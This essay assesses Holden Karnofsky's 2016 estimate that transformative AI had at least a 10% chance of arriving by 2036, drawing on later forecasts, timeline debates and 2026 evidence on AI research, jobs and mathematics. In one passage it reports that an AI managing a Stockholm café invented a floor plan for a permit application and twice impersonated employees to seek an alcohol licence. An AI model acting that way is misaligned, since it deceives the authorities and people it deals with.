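In the LessWrong debate over *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that a 30-year median was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020. But he doubted that it had changed the technical grants much, because people usually prefer to prepare for AI arriving early, when they think their work can make more difference. Another commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI risk would have had a lower priority without the forecast. This statement is strong evidence that the forecast affected Open Philanthropy's priorities, because Karnofsky wrote it long before anyone had a reason to defend the organization's record.

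Open Philanthropy's page on the OpenAI grant supports the same reply without relying on anyone's memory. It described transformative AI arriving within 20 years as "sooner than expected". Open Philanthropy evidently thought a later date more likely, as Yudkowsky says, but it still gave the earlier scenario as a reason to spend $30 million.

Yudkowsky was unmoved, arguing that researchers learn what a funder wants to hear and that money offered "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good. But the former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher remembered someone from Open Philanthropy refusing to tell grantees their own view on one question, for fear that the grantees would adopt it. Others noted that professional forecasters had predicted much slower AI progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff, which is odd if the forecasters were trying to please it. Yudkowsky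 suspected that Open Philanthropy had subtly encouraged disagreement in that direction, but accepted that some of the forecasters might simply have been wrong.

Part of his complaint about what Open Philanthropy promoted in public has better support. One participant in the LessWrong thread recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would attract people to AI without convincing them of the danger. If this account is right, some of Open Philanthropy's advisors were more worried that transformative AI would arrive early than its publications suggested.

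Karnofsky also replied. He conceded that his past timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the later evidence had been, but he objected to judging decisions by the accuracy of forecasts. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI were only ten, five or three years away. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made its grants worse, since many of them wanted less policy work and some wanted it to give money away as fast as possible. His distinction between forecasts and decisions also applies to the OpenAI grant, which could have been a mistake even if AGI does arrive early.

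## How the estimate looks in December 2026

After 2016, Open Philanthropy's researchers spent several years on detailed reports about when transformative AI might arrive, so readers can already partly check Karnofsky's claim that a thorough investigation would support his 10%. Karnofsky drew on reports by Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and others to make a new forecast in *AI Timelines* (2021). Cotra explained her definition of transformative AI in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) and revised her estimate in 2022. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives the lowest estimate.

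| Forecaster | Chance | What has to arrive | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 8% by 2036 | AGI, which is harder than transformative AI | Considers only how long people have tried, how much they have invested and that they have not yet succeeded |
| Cotra, 2020 | Over 10% by 2036 | AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster | Estimates the cost of training a model as large as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it |
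| Karnofsky, 2021 | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 | AI that brings a "qualitatively different future" | Weighs the reports together with a survey of AI researchers |
| Cotra, 2022 | About 35% by 2036 | AI that automates most AI research | Updates the 2020 estimate |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 0.4% by 2043 | AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost, in wide use | Multiplies the chances of ten necessary steps |

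Davidson's 8% is below Karnofsky's minimum, but Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do. Karnofsky's 2021 figure is higher than it looks because it covers only the last 15 of the 20 years. A 10% chance spread evenly over 20 years would leave only about 7.6% for those 15. The survey he cited implied about 20% by 2036. Outside experts had reviewed most of the reports, though some disagreed on significant points. Karnofsky conceded that no active expert consensus supported even a 10% chance by 2036.

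Cotra raised her estimate to 35% partly because she came to think that less capable AI could be transformative. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because that would soon produce AI able to automate the rest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI would learn faster than people do, and 16% that it would cost less than $25 an hour to run. They gave a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and 46% of building enough chips and power plants. The other five probabilities were for avoiding serious delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but thought their figures were fair.

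Their target is much stricter than Karnofsky's. His science condition requires neither capable robots in every trade nor enough chips to replace the world's workers. Running costs also look like a smaller obstacle now. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported an analysis by the safety group Redwood Research in which AI completed software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. Without the steps for robots, chip production and running costs, the other seven probabilities multiply to about 9%. Most of the disagreement with Karnofsky therefore comes from their stricter definition and their pessimistic view of costs.

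### Research without human help

The science condition requires AI to do a scientist's whole job unaided, and AI has come closest to this in mathematics. In May 2026 an unreleased general language model from OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, without using mathematical software. It worked through possible ways to refute the conjecture and persisted with one that a human mathematician had started and given up as too laborious.

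In July Wiblin was still a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) was arguing, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that the rapid progress AI had brought to mathematics would soon reach AI research.

Producing more proofs does not necessarily increase understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at an OpenAI summit in August, the mathematician Litt (2026) saw the start of a "massive explosion" of mathematical output. Litt also imagined, without predicting it, a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but progress in the field stalls anyway. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. Wiblin reported that AI tends to improve fastest where models get plenty of feedback on whether they are succeeding. A computer can check a proof without anyone running an experiment, whereas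 most new technologies need laboratories, equipment and years of testing.

AI research is a better test of whether AI can do a scientist's whole job. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote 80% of the code it merged, and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. It also tested whether its Mythos model could choose research directions. Mythos proposed a better direction than staff had taken in 64% of cases where staff thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI graders judged which direction was better.

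*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) was more cautious, arguing in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration.

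AI models still do poorly on long practical projects. In the AI Village, a project in which models carry out real-world tasks, the models raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed. Wiblin thought this was little to show for one to two years of work. A scientist working without help would have to both plan projects and carry them out, but Wiblin reported that the models spent far too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

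AI has not met the science condition. Karnofsky required the AI to develop some technology other than AI, so an AI that took over all of Anthropic's research would not meet the condition by doing so. But it would be a strong sign that AI was close to meeting the condition, because much of the same skill would carry over to other sciences.

### Most of the world's paid work

AI already does very well on short, clearly specified office tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test covers computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025 the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human answer over the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. But the later graders were AI systems, and Wiblin thought human judges might have been less generous to the model.

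Whole jobs are much harder for AI. On AA-Briefcase, a test in which models attempt a month of work in fields such as product management, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application, ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them, and twice impersonated employees to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The losses matter less than the kinds of mistakes, because many new cafés fail under human owners too.

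In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, written to friends and family in the spring, George Rosenfeld, a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, explained why AI worried him but acknowledged that it had not automated many jobs as of March 2026. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, similarly conceded in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn.

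Revenue gives a rough idea of how much paid work AI does. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. If all of this bought work at 3% of what people would have charged, AI would be doing work worth about $6.7 trillion a year. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that goes to workers, so half of the world's wages is at least $25 trillion. Even this very generous calculation gives about a quarter of the required amount. But the jobs condition depends on what AI could do if customers wanted it to, and revenue only measures what they buy.

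Physical work makes the other half of the condition, the share of jobs, even harder to meet. Farming alone employs about a quarter of the world's workers, and many others build, clean, cook, drive or care for people. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Such robots would still be far from able to run a farm or a building site. AI is therefore more likely to meet the jobs condition on share of wages than on share of jobs.

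### AI-centred technology

Nothing has come close to meeting the condition about AI-centred technology. Cyberattack may be the closest candidate. Anthropic announced that Mythos had found security vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to a note published with Rosenfeld's letter. Tools like that could do enormous damage, but they have not started a transition comparable to the spread of farming or industry. Surveillance and autonomous weapons have changed policing and war, so they are closer to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "narrowly transformative".

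The effects of current AI systems could still grow, and on Muehlhauser's reading the technology only has to exist by 2036. But if an AI-centred technology is going to transform the world, we should at least be able to see how it could do so. The most plausible route at present is AI that speeds up its own development, which would probably satisfy the other two conditions as well.

### How few breakthroughs it took

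In 2016 Karnofsky thought deep learning might be enough for transformative AI, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality. Progress since then fits this view well. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that now underlies most leading language models. Developers then trained ever larger transformers to predict unlabelled text, which largely overcame the one obstacle Karnofsky had named, the difficulty of unsupervised learning. From 2024 they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach models to reason through long problems. Critics could count these advances differently, but they could hardly describe them as dozens of inventions, each for a different ability.

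Recent progress also did not require the discoveries that many people thought were missing. In October 2025, sceptics argued that AI agents would remain unreliable until models could keep learning on the job. Within two months, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning during that time. The best explanation he knew of for the improvement was more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning.

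Karnofsky was less right about computing power. He gave it little weight, treating it mainly as a threshold that computers might already have passed. Companies have since made the same general methods far more capable by spending vastly more on computation.

The 2016 question about general and specialised methods has also come up again in a different form. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. If training on such tasks also makes models better at running a café or choosing a research programme, a few general methods may be enough. Otherwise, AI could be superhuman at programming and still mediocre at much of a scientist's job. Wiblin thought nobody outside the AI companies knew how far the skills carried over to other kinds of work.

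### Current forecasts

Forecasters now disagree mostly about whether AI will overtake experts in a year or two, or in a decade or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warned that they often have different milestones in mind. Some mean AI that can take over AI research, and others mean AI that beats experts at all mental work. The second milestone goes well beyond Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI in most respects, so transformative AI should be at least as likely as that milestone by any given date.

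Paul Christiano, who now works on AI for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. He thought existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years, and that there was no strong quantitative evidence against this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by November he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down.

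METR's findings about Anthropic prompted several revisions that month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had barely changed its dates in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November all its forecasters expected that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of that year. Tadepalli objected to the step from automated AI research to this broader ability, pointing out that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines think a lack of data from other kinds of work will hold AI back after that point.

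Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but changed his mind after watching AI's progress in areas where computers can check the results. He concluded that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

Wiblin's forecast in July was less definite. He thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Even if AI replaced Anthropic's whole research staff, a shortage of chips might limit the company to doubling its rate of progress. By 2030 the AI industry will also be using so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer grow by taking chips from other uses.

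Erdil shares some of these doubts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself so rapidly that it overtook all human experts. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Amodei, Olah and Karnofsky, who all contributed to the 2016 estimate, now work at Anthropic. Amodei, its chief executive, predicted AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined sceptically. In July 2025, Karnofsky said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that humanity was "potentially about to introduce the second advanced species ever". This suggests that he took an early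 arrival of transformative AI very seriously, but the remark does not give a probability. He is also no longer a disinterested forecaster, because his wife has a stake in Anthropic.

These forecasters know one another's work and read the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it independently. Rosenfeld acknowledged that most economists and policymakers do not expect AI to transform civilisation within a few years. But recent experience gives little reason to assume that enthusiasts exaggerate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they had overestimated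 progress only slightly.

### The 10% estimate with nine years left

Karnofsky did not divide his 10% among the 20 years. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 0.53% a year, which compounds to about 10% over 20 years. With no transformative AI so far and 9.4 years left, the chance of it arriving by May 2036 would now be about 4.8%. A forecaster who placed nearly all of the 10% in the second decade would still estimate close to 10%.

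Erdil, who is on the cautious side of that debate, gives 10–20% within three years. The upper end is above both figures, and even the lower end is about twice the probability that the flat rate gives for the next nine years. Christiano's one in three within a year is about 60 times the flat yearly rate.

Even if transformative AI arrives early, in 2030, that would not show that the 10% minimum was correct. The right probability in 2016 might have been 60%, 10% or only 2%. Checking such estimates against outcomes would require many similar forecasts, about one in ten of which should come true, but there is only one transition of this kind to forecast.

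Changes in informed opinion provide a little more evidence. Suppose the right figure in 2016 was 1%, so that transformative AI would arrive in one out of 100 such situations. Events that good forecasters rate at 20% happen a fifth of the time, so a well-founded forecast could later reach 20% in at most five of those situations. If the right figure was 10%, it could do so in as many as 50. Today's forecasts, if reasonable, are therefore much easier to reconcile with Karnofsky's 10% than with 1%.

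### Two forecasts of 5% or less

Leaving aside cases in which AI made the difference, Karnofsky gave at most 5% to each of two other developments by 2036.

One was meat grown from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat for buyers. He expected long experiments and regulation to slow it. Singapore allowed the sale of cultivated chicken in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but making the meat cheaply in large quantities has proved harder than getting legal approval. Companies have sold only tiny amounts, and several American states have banned it.

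The other was a cancer drug that worked as well as Gleevec but against many kinds of cancer. Gleevec, which US regulators approved in 2001, lets most people with chronic myeloid leukaemia live with the disease for many years. It works so well because it blocks the abnormal protein that drives that cancer, so its success is hard to repeat in cancers with different causes. Pembrolizumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, comes closest in breadth. Doctors already used it in 2016 and now give it for many cancers, but in most of them only a minority of patients respond.
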